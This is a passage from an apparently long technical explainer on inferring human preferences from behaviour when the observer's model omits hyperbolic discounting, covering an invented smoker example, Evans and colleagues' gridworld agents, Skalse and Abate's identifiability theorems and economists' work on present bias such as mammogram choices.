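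Switching from Bayesian updating to a single best estimate doesn't help either. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods both settle on the closest model. Error bars don't reveal the problem. After 100 days, a 95 per cent interval for the net value of smoking runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. After 10,000 days it would run from about 0.65 to 0.69, but the right answer would still be negative. Under misspecification the interval's width can also be wrong, so that it covers the closest value far more or far less often than its stated rate.

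Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to have a model of human behaviour entirely free of misspecification, and discounting is only one thing the observer might have wrong. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if an observer wrongly thinks a person could have done something, the observer may infer that the person strongly values not doing it. A smoker who is unable to abstain by the afternoon would look like one who prefers not to abstain. They also note that if someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes full knowledge will think the person wanted a walk. Similarly, a smoker who had never heard of the harm could leave the same record of 94 days in 100.

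### Predicting the smoker and understanding the smoker

The inferred reward of about +0.7 accurately predicts the smoker's daily behaviour. A test over the next 100 days would find about 94 cigarettes, as predicted, and an observer might take that as confirmation of the reward. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why this is a mistake. A reward is a latent variable, which the observer never sees and infers only to predict something else. Good predictions and plenty of data lead to the right value if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the variable called "the utility function" need not be one.

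Steinhardt compares the situation to fitting a straight line to points on a curve. The line may fit well wherever there are data, but its slope depends on which part of the curve the data came from. More points don't fix this, which distinguishes it from overfitting.

The same thing happens with the smoker's choices. Suppose that on some days the smoker makes a binding choice about tomorrow's cigarette instead of today's. A day ahead, smoking is worth −0.5 to the smoker, who therefore chooses it only about 12 times in 100. An observer whose model leaves out discounting expects smoking to be equally likely in both kinds of choice, and fits one net value to all of them. With a long record and $\beta = 4$, that value depends on the proportion of each kind of choice.

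| Choices about today | Choices about tomorrow | Inferred net value of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +0.67 |
| 90% | 10% | +0.44 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.03 |
| 0% | 100% | −0.50 |

Every row describes the same smoker. If the record contains mostly immediate choices, as records of everyday behaviour presumably do, the observer gets the sign wrong.

The observer's model fits a mixed record badly, which might alert the observer, but a more flexible reward function can hide the poor fit. Steinhardt imagines a model of drink purchases that leaves out temperature, so that anything in the data that correlates with warm days seems to cause a taste for cold drinks. Suppose our smoker makes all choices about tomorrow at a clinic and all choices about today at home. An observer who lets the reward depend on place will conclude that the smoker likes cigarettes chosen at home and dislikes cigarettes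 chosen at the clinic. This conclusion fits all the recorded choices, and the error shows only when someone at the clinic offers the smoker a cigarette to smoke on the spot. The observer expects the smoker to refuse 88 times in 100, but the smoker accepts 94 times in 100.

Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred value by whether it predicts well across many situations, including ones that haven't happened. That standard would catch both errors above, though he admits it is unclear how to train a model to meet it without observing the hypothetical situations.

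Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether an observer has understood a person's goals. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all 100, but a small error about how the plan works could easily make two of those predictions wrong, leaving the wrong theory with the higher score. Testing finer details, such as which boring tasks the person picks, may not favor the right theory either. Steinhardt and Evans point out that linguists once had good reason to expect language models built on grammatical trees to predict text better than models that treat it as little more than a chain of words, but the simpler models did better.

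They also think a theory of someone's values can predict his choices in every situation and still be wrong. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of imagined circumstances, and they argue that standard IRL would accept it even with unlimited data from all those circumstances. Bob is a harder case than the invented smoker, whose choices about tomorrow provide some evidence against such a theory. The example also depends on the judgement that Bob doesn't really value smoking, which they say people draw from their experience of addiction. Whether that judgement is right is a separate question from what the data can show.

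### Could the smoker simply be very impatient?

So far the observer has ignored discounting, but the standard behavioural models allow exponential discounting, so an observer using them can explain the smoking by impatience. An exponential discounter with these rewards values the cigarette at $4 - 10\gamma^2$, which is positive whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.63. At $\gamma = 0.58$ the value is +0.67, and the predicted frequency of smoking is 94 days in 100.

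The advantage of this reading is that its rewards are correct, so an assistant that added them up without discounting would get −6. But the observer had to know both rewards beforehand. The daily choices reveal only the difference in value at the moment of choice, and many combinations of rewards and discount factor produce the same difference. If the pleasure is 4, a harm of −10 with $\gamma = 0.58$ fits as well as a harm of −3.7 with $\gamma = 0.95$. Rawat and Rust report that researchers often assume the discount factor in advance, and someone who assumed a reasonable-looking 0.95 would again underestimate the harm by almost two thirds.

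Impatience also fails to explain the smoker's choices about tomorrow. For an exponential discounter, delaying the whole cigarette by a day multiplies its value by 0.58, which lowers it to +0.38 but can't make it negative. The very impatient smoker would therefore choose tomorrow's cigarette about 82 times in 100, whereas the hyperbolic smoker does so 12 times.

The error grows with the delay. At this value of $\gamma$, a reward 30 days away keeps about one fourteen-millionth of its value, so the observer expects the smoker to choose 1 unit today over anything less than about 14 million units in 30 days. The smoker, who discounts hyperbolically, would wait for anything above 31 units.

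### A smoker who pays for help

Some smokers also act on the wish to quit. Suppose that each evening a friend offers to lock away the next day's cigarettes for an immediate fee of 0.2. A sophisticated smoker knows that they will smoke with probability 0.94 if cigarettes are in reach, and judged from the evening before, smoking is worth −0.5. Refusing the offer therefore has an expected value of about −0.47, while accepting it has a value of −0.2. With the usual slips, the smoker accepts on about 74% of evenings.

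The observer who assumes no discounting has concluded that smoking is worth +0.67, so paying 0.2 to prevent it looks like a mistake of 0.87. Softmax allows a mistake that large on about 3 evenings in 100, but the smoker pays on 74. That is too often to be noise, as the smoking was, so the observer has to infer a reward for the payment itself. This reward has to be about 1.1, which is more than the inferred net value of a cigarette. The observer therefore concludes that the smoker likes smoking and also likes paying friends to prevent it.

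Suppose the friend keeps taking the money but stops locking the cigarettes away, and the smoker knows it. An observer who thinks the smoker enjoys paying expects them to be even keener now that they also keep the cigarettes, and predicts payment on 98 evenings in 100. The actual smoker has no reason to pay and does so only by accident, on about 31 evenings in 100.

A noisy agent that slightly dislikes smoking, but knows it will sometimes smoke by mistake, gains a little from having the cigarettes out of reach, and could in principle pay for that. With $\beta = 4$, the gain is at most 0.07, well below the price, and it reaches 0.07 only for an agent that smokes on about 22 days in 100, so it can't explain both the payments and the 94 days.

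People do pay to constrain their own later choices. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* gives the example of hiring a personal trainer to force one out of bed at six in the morning, and observes that a rational agent would never do so, because it could simply follow yesterday's plan. People can also constrain themselves without spending money. In one case from Evans and colleagues, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, and on the café trip takes a longer route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to explain the café trip as noise, even though the detour is the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Treating the trip as noise also makes the model's predictions of later choices vaguer.

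## Inferring preferences and time inconsistency together

An observer who doesn't know whether the smoker is time-inconsistent can infer that along with the smoker's preferences. Suppose the observer compares two explanations of the invented smoker's choices: a cigarette worth +0.67 with no discounting, and hyperbolic discounting with $k=1$ and the smoker's true rewards. Both fit the choices about today equally well, so those choices leave the odds unchanged. But a hyperbolic discounter would refuse tomorrow's cigarette with probability 0.88, while a smoker who doesn't discount would refuse it with probability 0.065. One refusal therefore multiplies the odds in favour of hyperbolic discounting by about 14, and three refusals by about 2,500.

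Evans and colleagues generalized this comparison to agents who make a sequence of choices. They modeled how an agent with a given bias would plan, then used Bayes' rule to infer the agent's preferences and bias together from its actions.

### Planning with a delay counter

For an agent without bias, the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$EU_s[a] = U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s'}[a']\big].$$

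Here $U(s,a)$ is the immediate utility (the reward), $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent will take there. The agent chooses actions using the softmax formula, and it accounts for its own later mistakes because $a'$ comes from the same formula.

To add hyperbolic discounting, Evans and colleagues give the agent a counter $d$, the number of steps between the present and the moment it is imagining:

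$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

Let $C(s,d)$ stand for the softmax choice an agent makes in state $s$ with the counter at $d$. Whenever the agent really acts, the counter is at 0. The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they imagine the next action $a'$:

- naive: $a' \sim C(s', d+1)$
- sophisticated: $a' \sim C(s', 0)$

The naive agent predicts its later choices as if it will still measure every delay from today, while the sophisticated agent correctly predicts that it will measure delays from the moment of each later choice. When deciding what to do now, both agents discount the predicted rewards by their delay from the present.

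Evans and colleagues wrote these agents as short programs in WebPPL, a programming language that can use a model of random choices to infer the probable causes of an observed result. One function picks an action. Another computes an action's expected utility by simulating the next state and calling the first function to get the agent's action there. Changing one argument from "delay + 1" to 0 turns a naive agent into a sophisticated one. A researcher can study another bias by editing the program, and WebPPL still does the inference.

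### Two walks to lunch

The test environment is a gridworld, a small map of squares on which an agent walks to a restaurant. It has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical branches of a doughnut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start, and D2 is beside the shortest route to the café. One agent, Alice, starts along that route but turns off to eat at D2. Her choice is strange whichever food she prefers, because D1 was the closer place for doughnuts and stopping at D2 kept her from reaching the café. Another agent, Beth, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids D2.

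Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Let a doughnut bring 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and let the café bring nothing on arrival and 12 a step later. D1 is 4 steps from the start and D2 is 5. The café is 7 steps away by the direct route and 9 by the detour. At the corner beside D2, the shop is 1 step away and the café is 3. With $k=1$ and no random slips, the values are:

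| Destination | Value from the start | Value at the corner beside D2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1.00 | – |
| D2 | 0.81 | 3.00 |
| Café, direct route | 1.33 | 2.40 |
| Café, detour | 1.09 | – |

Alice is naive. At the start she imagines herself at the corner with the counter at 4, where the café still scores higher than D2 (1.33 to 0.81), so she expects to walk past D2. When she gets there the counter is back at 0, D2 scores higher than the café (3.00 to 2.40), and she goes in.

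Beth is sophisticated, so she predicts her choice at the corner with the counter at 0 and sees that she would turn into D2. This makes the direct route worth only 0.81 to her, and she takes the detour, which is worth 1.09. If there were no detour, she would go to D1, which is worth 1.00. In Evans and colleagues' account, Beth also falls back on D1, unless she values the café so much that she can count on resisting D2.

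Alice gives in because the doughnut's immediate utility, the pleasure, comes one step before its delayed utility, the cost. If the doughnut gave its whole net utility of 4 on arrival, D2 would be worth 2.00 at the corner and she would walk on to the café.

If the other numbers are known, an observer can infer from Alice's walk that the café's delayed utility is between 9 and 15. Below 9 she would have gone to D1 from the start, and above 15 she would have walked past D2. From Beth's walk, the observer can infer a value between 11 and 15, since below 11 the detour isn't worth the trouble and above 15 she doesn't need it. Similarly, under the model of Evans and colleagues, either Alice is very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, but not too much more. For Beth, the inferred utility of the café depends on the inferred $k$, because a steeper discounter needs a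 better café to make the detour worthwhile.

### When a false belief explains the same walk

The observer has to infer the agent's utilities, beliefs about the world, type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), discount constant $k$ and softmax constant $\beta$. Evans and colleagues assume that, before the observer sees any behaviour, the unknowns are independent and every value in a fixed range is equally likely. The observer then updates all the unknowns together from the sequence of actions, as Ramachandran and Amir did for the reward alone.

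Beliefs are on the list because a mistake about the world can look exactly like a response to temptation. If the noodle shop is closed, someone who wants noodles but doesn't know this could walk there, find it shut and go on to the café, taking the same steps as Beth. If the agent thought the shop was probably open, the best explanation under the model is a strong taste for noodles, but if the agent knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of a taste for noodles. Similarly, Alice may not have known that D1 was there.

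One walk is not enough to tell these explanations apart, so the model assigns some probability to each. A longer history could help. If someone takes Beth's detour again the next day, after seeing that the noodle shop is closed, they are probably not looking for noodles.

For many smokers, a history of this kind makes false belief a poor explanation. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, describes Fred, who smokes every day, has tried to quit several times and still wants to, and knows both the health effects and what the cravings are like. According to the textbook, a craving changes what Fred wants but gives him no new information about the world. A change of belief requires a new observation, so the craving does not make him believe, even for a few minutes, that smoking is a good idea.

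### The café once, doughnuts twice

The last case in the previous section, with two doughnut meals and one detour to the café, is a harder test because the agent may not prefer the food it eats most often. The café trip is the same walk Beth took. For the other two trips, Evans and colleagues changed the map by closing a road and adding a third doughnut shop. If the closed road rules out the detour, a sophisticated agent who prefers the café may go straight for doughnuts, as Beth would, so those meals are only weak evidence of a taste for doughnuts.

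The model gives a probability of only 0.59 (±0.05) that the agent prefers the café, whereas a count of meals suggests that it prefers doughnuts. This probability depends on how much noise the observer expected beforehand, because a very noisy agent that prefers doughnuts could have gone to the café by accident. As Evans and colleagues make high noise less likely in the prior, the probability rises above 0.59.

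### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Alice and Beth are paths on a map and have no preferences beyond those a model assigns them, so nobody can check these inferences against the truth. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model's inferences with the judgements of people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They treated human judgement as a gold standard for simple, everyday situations, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work.

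In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's or Beth's walk, after seeing two earlier trips suggesting that the agent preferred the café. They then scored four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. However, participants already had evidence of the agent's preference from the earlier trips, and temptation was on the list they were given, though that list came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own explanations.

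The second experiment removed the history and the assurance that the agent knew the map. People saw a single walk and explained it in their own words, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. One wrote that for Alice "the temptation was too much to fight", but false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. The model's three highest-ranking explanations for each walk matched people's. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it produces these walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, like the 9 to 15 in the example above. If the observer starts with a wide range of possible utilities, most time-inconsistent agents would have walked somewhere else.

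In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and said which restaurant the agent preferred. Of these, 27 (54 per cent) chose the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 7 points, but that is about one standard error for a sample of 50. A 95 per cent interval would be about twice as wide, from 40 to 68 per cent, so the result is consistent with an even split.

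The 54 per cent is also hard to compare with the model's 0.59, because one is a share of people and the other is a degree of confidence. If all 50 people had thought the café 59 per cent likely and named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have said the café. The result is better evidence for the more modest conclusion that people don't simply assume others prefer what they choose most often. If they did, nearly everyone would have said doughnuts, but about half did not.

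Agreement with onlookers is a limited standard. The project's proposal, which Kumar reproduces, was to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgements about their preferences. The three experiments instead asked people about a stranger on a drawn map. Evans and colleagues named more realistic settings and a better standard than human inference as the priorities for later work.

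### Procrastinators, hikers and chocolate

The textbook applies the same method to a task with a deadline, much like the one Alice left to the last day in the previous section. Doing the work has a utility of -1, the reward for finishing comes a step later, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. With two days left, an observer who assumes the agent is optimal puts the probability that it will do the work at the last minute at 0.005. An observer who also considers naive discounting puts it at about 0.2. The second probability is no higher because the agent may be unbiased and not care about the task, or may discount so steeply that it never does the work.

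A naive agent with $k=2$ and an initial reward of 4 would behave this way. On the first day, working now is worth $-1 + 4/3 = 0.33$ and working tomorrow is worth $-1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45$, so it waits. It makes a similar comparison each morning and keeps waiting. By the last possible day, eight days later, the reward is down to 3.2. Working now is worth $-1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07$ and the only alternative is never to do it, so the agent works. As in the earlier deadline example, the observer who assumed optimality can explain the delay only by assuming extreme noise, while the one who considered discounting raises its estimate of the reward and barely changes its estimate of the noise.

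Allowing for the bias doesn't always make this much difference. In talk slides, Evans and colleagues describe an agent who promises to comment on a friend's draft and never does. Both observers infer that the agent places little value on helping the friend, though the one who allows for discounting infers a somewhat higher value.

*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a companion paper from 2015, extends the method to people who take shortcuts in planning. In one example from the slides, a hiker chooses between a short peak and a taller, more spectacular one that carries a small risk of death or injury. He knows the risk but judges it by imagining a limited number of outcomes. If the risk is 1 per cent and he imagines ten climbs, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them ends in disaster and he sets off for the tall peak. An observer who assumes he calculated the risk exactly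 will overestimate how much he values the view compared with his safety. Kumar reports that such mistakes can become arbitrarily bad in the paper's scenarios.

Short-sighted planning creates a similar problem. In an example from the textbook, an agent chooses each round between an option that always gives chocolate and an unknown one, which it thinks has a 30 per cent chance of giving champagne every time and otherwise always gives nothing. The agent values champagne at 20 and always picks chocolate. An optimal agent would do this in a two-round game only if it valued chocolate at 9.2 or more, and in a ten-round game only if it valued chocolate at 16.2 or more, because a longer game leaves more rounds to enjoy any champagne it finds. An agent that looks only one round ahead would do it whenever chocolate is worth more than 6. An observer who assumes optimality will therefore infer a stronger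 taste for chocolate in longer games, even though the agent may simply not be looking ahead.

### Why the maps are so small

Evans and colleagues calculated their probabilities exactly, by dividing each unknown into a grid of values and enumerating the combinations. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Two utilities for each of three kinds of restaurant, plus the discount and softmax constants, make eight unknowns. With ten values for each, there are 100 million combinations for every type of agent, before the observer considers any false beliefs, and the observer needs to know how an agent with each combination would plan.

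Planning also takes a lot of computation. An agent with three possible actions at each step has nine sequences to consider after two steps and 59,049 after ten. Many of these pass through the same states, so a program can store and reuse results, and its running time then grows only polynomially with the number of states and steps. Reusing results helps much less when the agent is uncertain about the world, because the program has to plan for every belief the agent might come to hold. According to the textbook, even simple problems of this kind become intractable as they grow.

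The other main limit is that someone has to write the list of biases, and a faster computer would not change that. If the true bias is missing, the model will select the closest one listed, so it could misclassify the poor foresight of Gabaix and Laibson's driver as hyperbolic discounting.

### Later methods

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) assume that the observer knows the reward and has to infer only the discount function. Their data are the times when a person switches from one action to another. The two actions must be equally attractive at the moment of a switch, so the algorithm searches for the discount parameters that minimize the difference in value across all the recorded switches.

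For the smoker, the switch comes about eight hours before the cigarette. If the observer knows that the pleasure is worth 4 and the harm −10, only $k=1$ makes the two cancel at that moment. If the switch had come a day before, $k$ would have to be 3.

Schultheis and colleagues tried the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent decides when to spend its income and when to invest it. In the other, an agent moves along a line between a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away. Even after they added noise to the switching times, the algorithm's error was low for parameters close to the true ones. They planned experiments with people but had not run any.

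Their simulated agents also differ from the smoker because they never go back on their original plan. Schultheis and colleagues interpret discounting as a response to the risk that something will end the task before the reward arrives. The agent doesn't know how high this risk is, and averaging over the possibilities gives a hyperbolic curve. The longer the agent survives, the lower it thinks the risk is and the more patient it becomes, so in the first task it spends early on and invests later. Skalse and Abate call an agent that keeps to its original plan resolute. A resolute smoker with $k=1$ and the rewards above would smoke only on the first day, whereas the actual smoker smokes every day while planning to stop the next.

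*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* derives time inconsistency from two systems within one person, each with its own reward function and discount rate. A sophisticated person in this model maximises $V_2 + \psi V_1$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values of a plan to the two systems and $\psi$ is the weight on system 1. Choices with consequences in the near future reflect both reward functions, while choices that matter only in the distant future look as if the person cared only about system 2's. The smoker's choices about next month's cigarettes would therefore reflect what system 2 wants, while choices about tonight's would reflect a mixture of what both systems want.

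Schultheis and colleagues assume that the reward is known in advance, which makes the inference much easier. If an observer knows only that the smoker's pleasure is worth 4, a harm of −12 with $k=1.5$ produces a switch at the same hour as a harm of −10 with $k=1$, so the observer can't tell them apart from the time of the switch.

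## What stays hidden even when the discounting is modelled correctly

An observer who knows exactly how the smoker discounts can still get the rewards wrong. Suppose it knows that $k=1$ and $\beta=4$ and has an endless record of daily choices. From that record it can learn only that smoking beats abstaining by 0.67 at the moment of choice. An immediate pleasure of 4 followed two days later by a harm of −10 produces this number. So does a pleasure of 2 followed by a harm of −4 after the same delay, or no pleasure followed by a benefit of 2.

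An exponential discounter's behaviour also leaves the reward ambiguous, up to potential shaping, but this is harmless as long as whoever uses the inferred reward discounts at the demonstrator's rate. That condition is harder to accept for a hyperbolic discounter, such as the smoker who decides today not to smoke tomorrow but wants the cigarette when tomorrow comes. An assistant that plans for the smoker will probably discount more consistently, and it then matters which of the rewards that fit the smoker's behaviour the assistant has inferred. Skalse and Abate worked out how large this ambiguity is in the 2025 paper that contains the gym example.

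### Softmax versions of the three agents

They give the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents the usual softmax rule and call the results Boltzmann-naive, Boltzmann-sophisticated and Boltzmann-resolute. Only the Q-values differ. For the naive agent,

$$Q^N(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \max_\pi V^{\pi,1}(s')\big],$$

where $V^{\pi,1}(s')$ is the value of following policy $\pi$ from the next state, with delays counted from 1 because that state is one step away. The maximum is where the naivety comes in, since the agent assumes it will carry out whichever plan looks best today. After $t$ steps, the resolute agent uses the same formula but counts delays from $t+1$. The sophisticated agent's $Q^S$ uses what the agent will really do later instead of the best plan.

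At the start of the gym example, buying the membership is worth +1 to the naive agent, who expects to exercise, and −1 to the sophisticated agent, who expects to go home. Going home at once is worth 0. With $\beta=1$, the naive agent buys the membership 73% of the time and the sophisticated agent 27% of the time.

Defining $Q^S$ also requires a rule for breaking ties. Suppose a sophisticated agent with $k=1$ will later choose between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 one step later. At that point, both are worth 1, so it could take either. One step earlier, they are worth 1/2 and 2/3, so the value of reaching the choice depends on how the agent will break the tie. Skalse and Abate assume that it picks each option equally often. Their agents also plan as if they will never make mistakes, whereas those that Evans and colleagues programmed allow for their own later mistakes.

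### Two rewards for the same gym-goer

A softmax choice depends only on the differences between Q-values in the same state. Two rewards therefore produce the same behaviour exactly when

$$Q_2(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

for some potential $\Phi$, a number for each state. Skalse and Abate call this naive potential shaping when the Q-values are $Q^N$, and sophisticated potential shaping when they are $Q^S$. They prove that the Boltzmann-naive and Boltzmann-sophisticated policies determine the reward up to these changes and no further.

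Every choice of potentials corresponds to some reward, which can be found by working backwards from the states where the episode must end at the next step, setting rewards that give the required Q-values. Exponential discounting has a single formula for this reward, but the formula relies on a constant discount factor, and hyperbolic discounting has no simple equivalent.

In the gym example, the second reward below adds 20 for entering the gym and subtracts 40 for leaving it, whether the agent leaves by exercising or by going home.

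| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

At the start, the charge of 40 is one step away and has a weight of 1/2, so it cancels the bonus of 20. Inside the gym, the charge applies to both exits, so it can't affect the choice between them. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents therefore each behave the same under either reward at every $\beta$.

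Suppose an assistant uses the inferred reward to plan with exponential discounting at $\gamma=0.9$. Under the first reward, joining and exercising is worth $-1 - 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9$, so the assistant recommends it. Under the second, the charge weighs 36 and no longer cancels the bonus, so joining and exercising is worth $-7.1$ and the assistant recommends staying away from the gym. The assistant cannot learn which recommendation is right by observing this person in this environment, however long it watches.

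### How general the problem is

Two theorems make the point in general. Let $f$ and $g$ each be any of the three softmax models, let $d_1$ be the demonstrator's discount function and let $d_2$ be the one somebody wants to plan with. Theorem 8 concerns the case where $d_1$ and $d_2$ differ at some delay that an episode could be long enough to include. There is then an environment in which every reward $R_1$ has a counterpart $R_2$ with

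$$f_{d_1}(R_1) = f_{d_1}(R_2) \quad\text{but}\quad g_{d_2}(R_1) \neq g_{d_2}(R_2).$$

The demonstrator behaves the same way under both rewards, but an agent with the new discounting behaves differently under each. If the new discounting is exponential, one can also choose $R_2$ so that its optimal policy differs from that of $R_1$.

The proof adds $x$ to the immediate alternative and $x/d_1(t)$ to a reward $t$ steps away. The demonstrator values these two additions equally. For the smoker, $x=4$ raises the reward for abstaining from 0 to 4 and the reward two days after smoking from −10 to +2. Smoking still beats abstaining by 0.67 at the moment of choice. But at $\gamma=0.95$, smoking is worse than abstaining by 5.0 under the original reward and better by 1.8 under the new one.

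Theorem 8 guarantees only that some troublesome environment exists. Theorem 9 covers nearly all episodic environments, but it requires the two discount functions to differ at the first step ($d_1(1) \neq d_2(1)$). The environment only needs a state that the agent's actions can make more or less likely. The proof then does to that state what the second reward did to the gym. For a hyperbolic discounter with $k=1$, the theorem applies to every exponential discounter except the one with $\gamma=0.5$.

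In both theorems, Skalse and Abate prove that every reward has a bad counterpart, but they don't estimate how often an algorithm would choose it. They also let the reward for any transition be any number. A penalty of 40 for leaving a gym would be an odd preference, so a Bayesian observer with a sensible prior would give it little weight. But the observer would be relying on the prior, because the behaviour is consistent with both rewards.

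The results also require episodes with a fixed maximum length. The hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so a reward of 1 at every step forever would have infinite value, and plans could not be meaningfully compared. Skalse and Abate have no exact account of the ambiguity for the Boltzmann-resolute agent, whose policy can change with time, although Theorems 8 and 9 apply to it too.

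### Why economists need an extra assumption

Economists call the same task dynamic discrete choice estimation, and they often want to learn the discount factor from the data as well. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people with Laibson's weights $1, \beta\delta, \beta\delta^2$ and so on. In their notation $\beta$ is the present-bias factor, and the softmax constant is 1. For an action $a$ and a reference action whose reward they set to zero,

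$$\ln\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(\text{ref} \mid x)} = u_a(x) + \beta\delta\,\Delta(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u_a(x)$ is the immediate reward and $\Delta(x)$ is the difference in expected future value between the two actions. The observer gets the log odds on the left side from the data. In the last period there is no future, so the log odds give the reward directly. In the period before, the observer picks any $\beta$ and $\delta$, calculates the future term, subtracts it from the log odds, and treats the remainder as the reward. Repeating this back to the first period produces exactly one set of rewards that fits the data perfectly. Every $\beta$ and $\delta$ has such a set, so no record of choices can show that the observer picked the wrong values.

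Rawat and Rust make a related point by counting unknowns. Once the observer fixes the reward of one action in each state, there are as many unknown rewards as independent choice probabilities, so the data cannot determine the discount factor as well. Fixing those rewards can also introduce an error that goes undetected, because the model can fit perfectly even if the assumed values are wrong.

The usual remedy is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some feature of the situation affects the future but not the immediate reward. Suppose two smokers enjoy a cigarette equally, but smoking today will reduce one smoker's reward next period by an extra 2 units, perhaps because an insurer is about to test him. Their immediate rewards cancel in the comparison, so if his log odds of smoking are 0.8 lower, a reward next period must count for 0.4 times as much as the same reward now.

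Abbring and Daljord had already shown, in *Identifying the discount factor* (2020), that restrictions of this kind generally narrow an exponential discount factor to a finite set of values. Present bias adds a second factor, so the observer needs at least two restrictions. Abbring and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate cases, at most $(T-t_a)(T-t_b)$ pairs $(\beta,\delta)$ fit, where $T$ is the number of periods and $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the periods to which the restrictions apply. For a problem without an end date, the limit is the square of the number of states. Each pair that fits has its own unique set of rewards. There may also be no pair that fits, in which case the data reject the model.

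### Present bias that the data reveal only faintly

A finite list of candidates is of limited help, because the data can barely distinguish some values off the list from those on it. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people making choices over three periods, with $\beta=0.8$ and $\delta=0.5$. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both numbers. When they drew 100 datasets with ordinary sampling error, the estimates of the product $\beta\delta$ stayed fairly close to 0.4, but the separate estimates were scattered along the curve $\beta = 0.4/\delta$. Along that curve, a strong present bias with patient long-run discounting looks much like a weak bias with impatient discounting.

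The discount weights roughly explain why present bias is hard to detect in data from these simulated people. They give a reward next period a weight of 0.4 and a reward two periods away a weight of 0.2. An exponential discounter with $\gamma=0.4$ would use 0.4 and 0.16, so most of the evidence for present bias has to come from the difference between 0.2 and 0.16. When Abbring and colleagues fitted an exponential model to data from the present-biased people, they got a discount factor of 0.40.

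Margarine purchases offer many exclusion restrictions. The price of a rival brand doesn't change how much shoppers enjoy the brand they buy, but it can change how attractive it is to become loyal to that brand. With 30 price levels and four brands, Abbring and colleagues count 120 states and 3,400 usable pairs of states. An earlier analysis of the same data, which assumed exponential discounting, estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. At that rate, a reward a year away would count for about $10^{-20}$ of the same reward now. This is hard to believe of people who also save for retirement, so the estimate may instead mean that shoppers don't think ahead when they buy margarine.

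### Women who put off a mammogram

Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied the approach to a higher-stakes decision, whether to have a mammogram. They used 12,307 observations of 7,021 American women aged 51 to 64, from a survey that interviews people every two years. About 76 per cent had a mammogram in the survey year. In the model, a mammogram has an immediate downside, mostly discomfort and worry, and lowers the chance of death or poor health two years later.

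Fang and Wang's exclusion restrictions include whether a woman's mother was still alive or had lived past 70. Having a long-lived mother predicts better survival, and they assume it doesn't affect how unpleasant the mammogram is. They estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ at about 0.72 each over a two-year period, so the combined factor is about 0.52, meaning that a benefit two years away counts for about 0.52 of an immediate one. They estimated the present-bias factor that the women expected to have in future at 0.9999. Taken literally, this means the women were almost completely naive, putting off the mammogram while fully expecting to be more patient next time. Using information about fathers instead of mothers raised the combined factor to 0.60.

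These numbers depend on assumptions that are easy to doubt. Health insurance is also an exclusion variable, although it presumably affects what a woman pays for the mammogram. A mother's early death might make the test more frightening as well as more useful. Women with long-lived mothers were less likely to have a mammogram, while women with long-lived fathers were more likely to. Both groups had a lower risk of death. The model allows both patterns to be explained only by the women's future prospects.

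Fang and Wang argued that their restrictions pin down all three factors. In *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) pointed out that the central claim, of "generic" identification, used a definition loose enough to include models whose factors no data could pin down. They also found the proof incorrect and incomplete. Abbring and colleagues think the restrictions might still pin down the factors in Fang and Wang's model, but their own theorem covers only sophisticated people, and Fang and Wang estimated that the women were naive.

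### Choosing tomorrow's cigarette today

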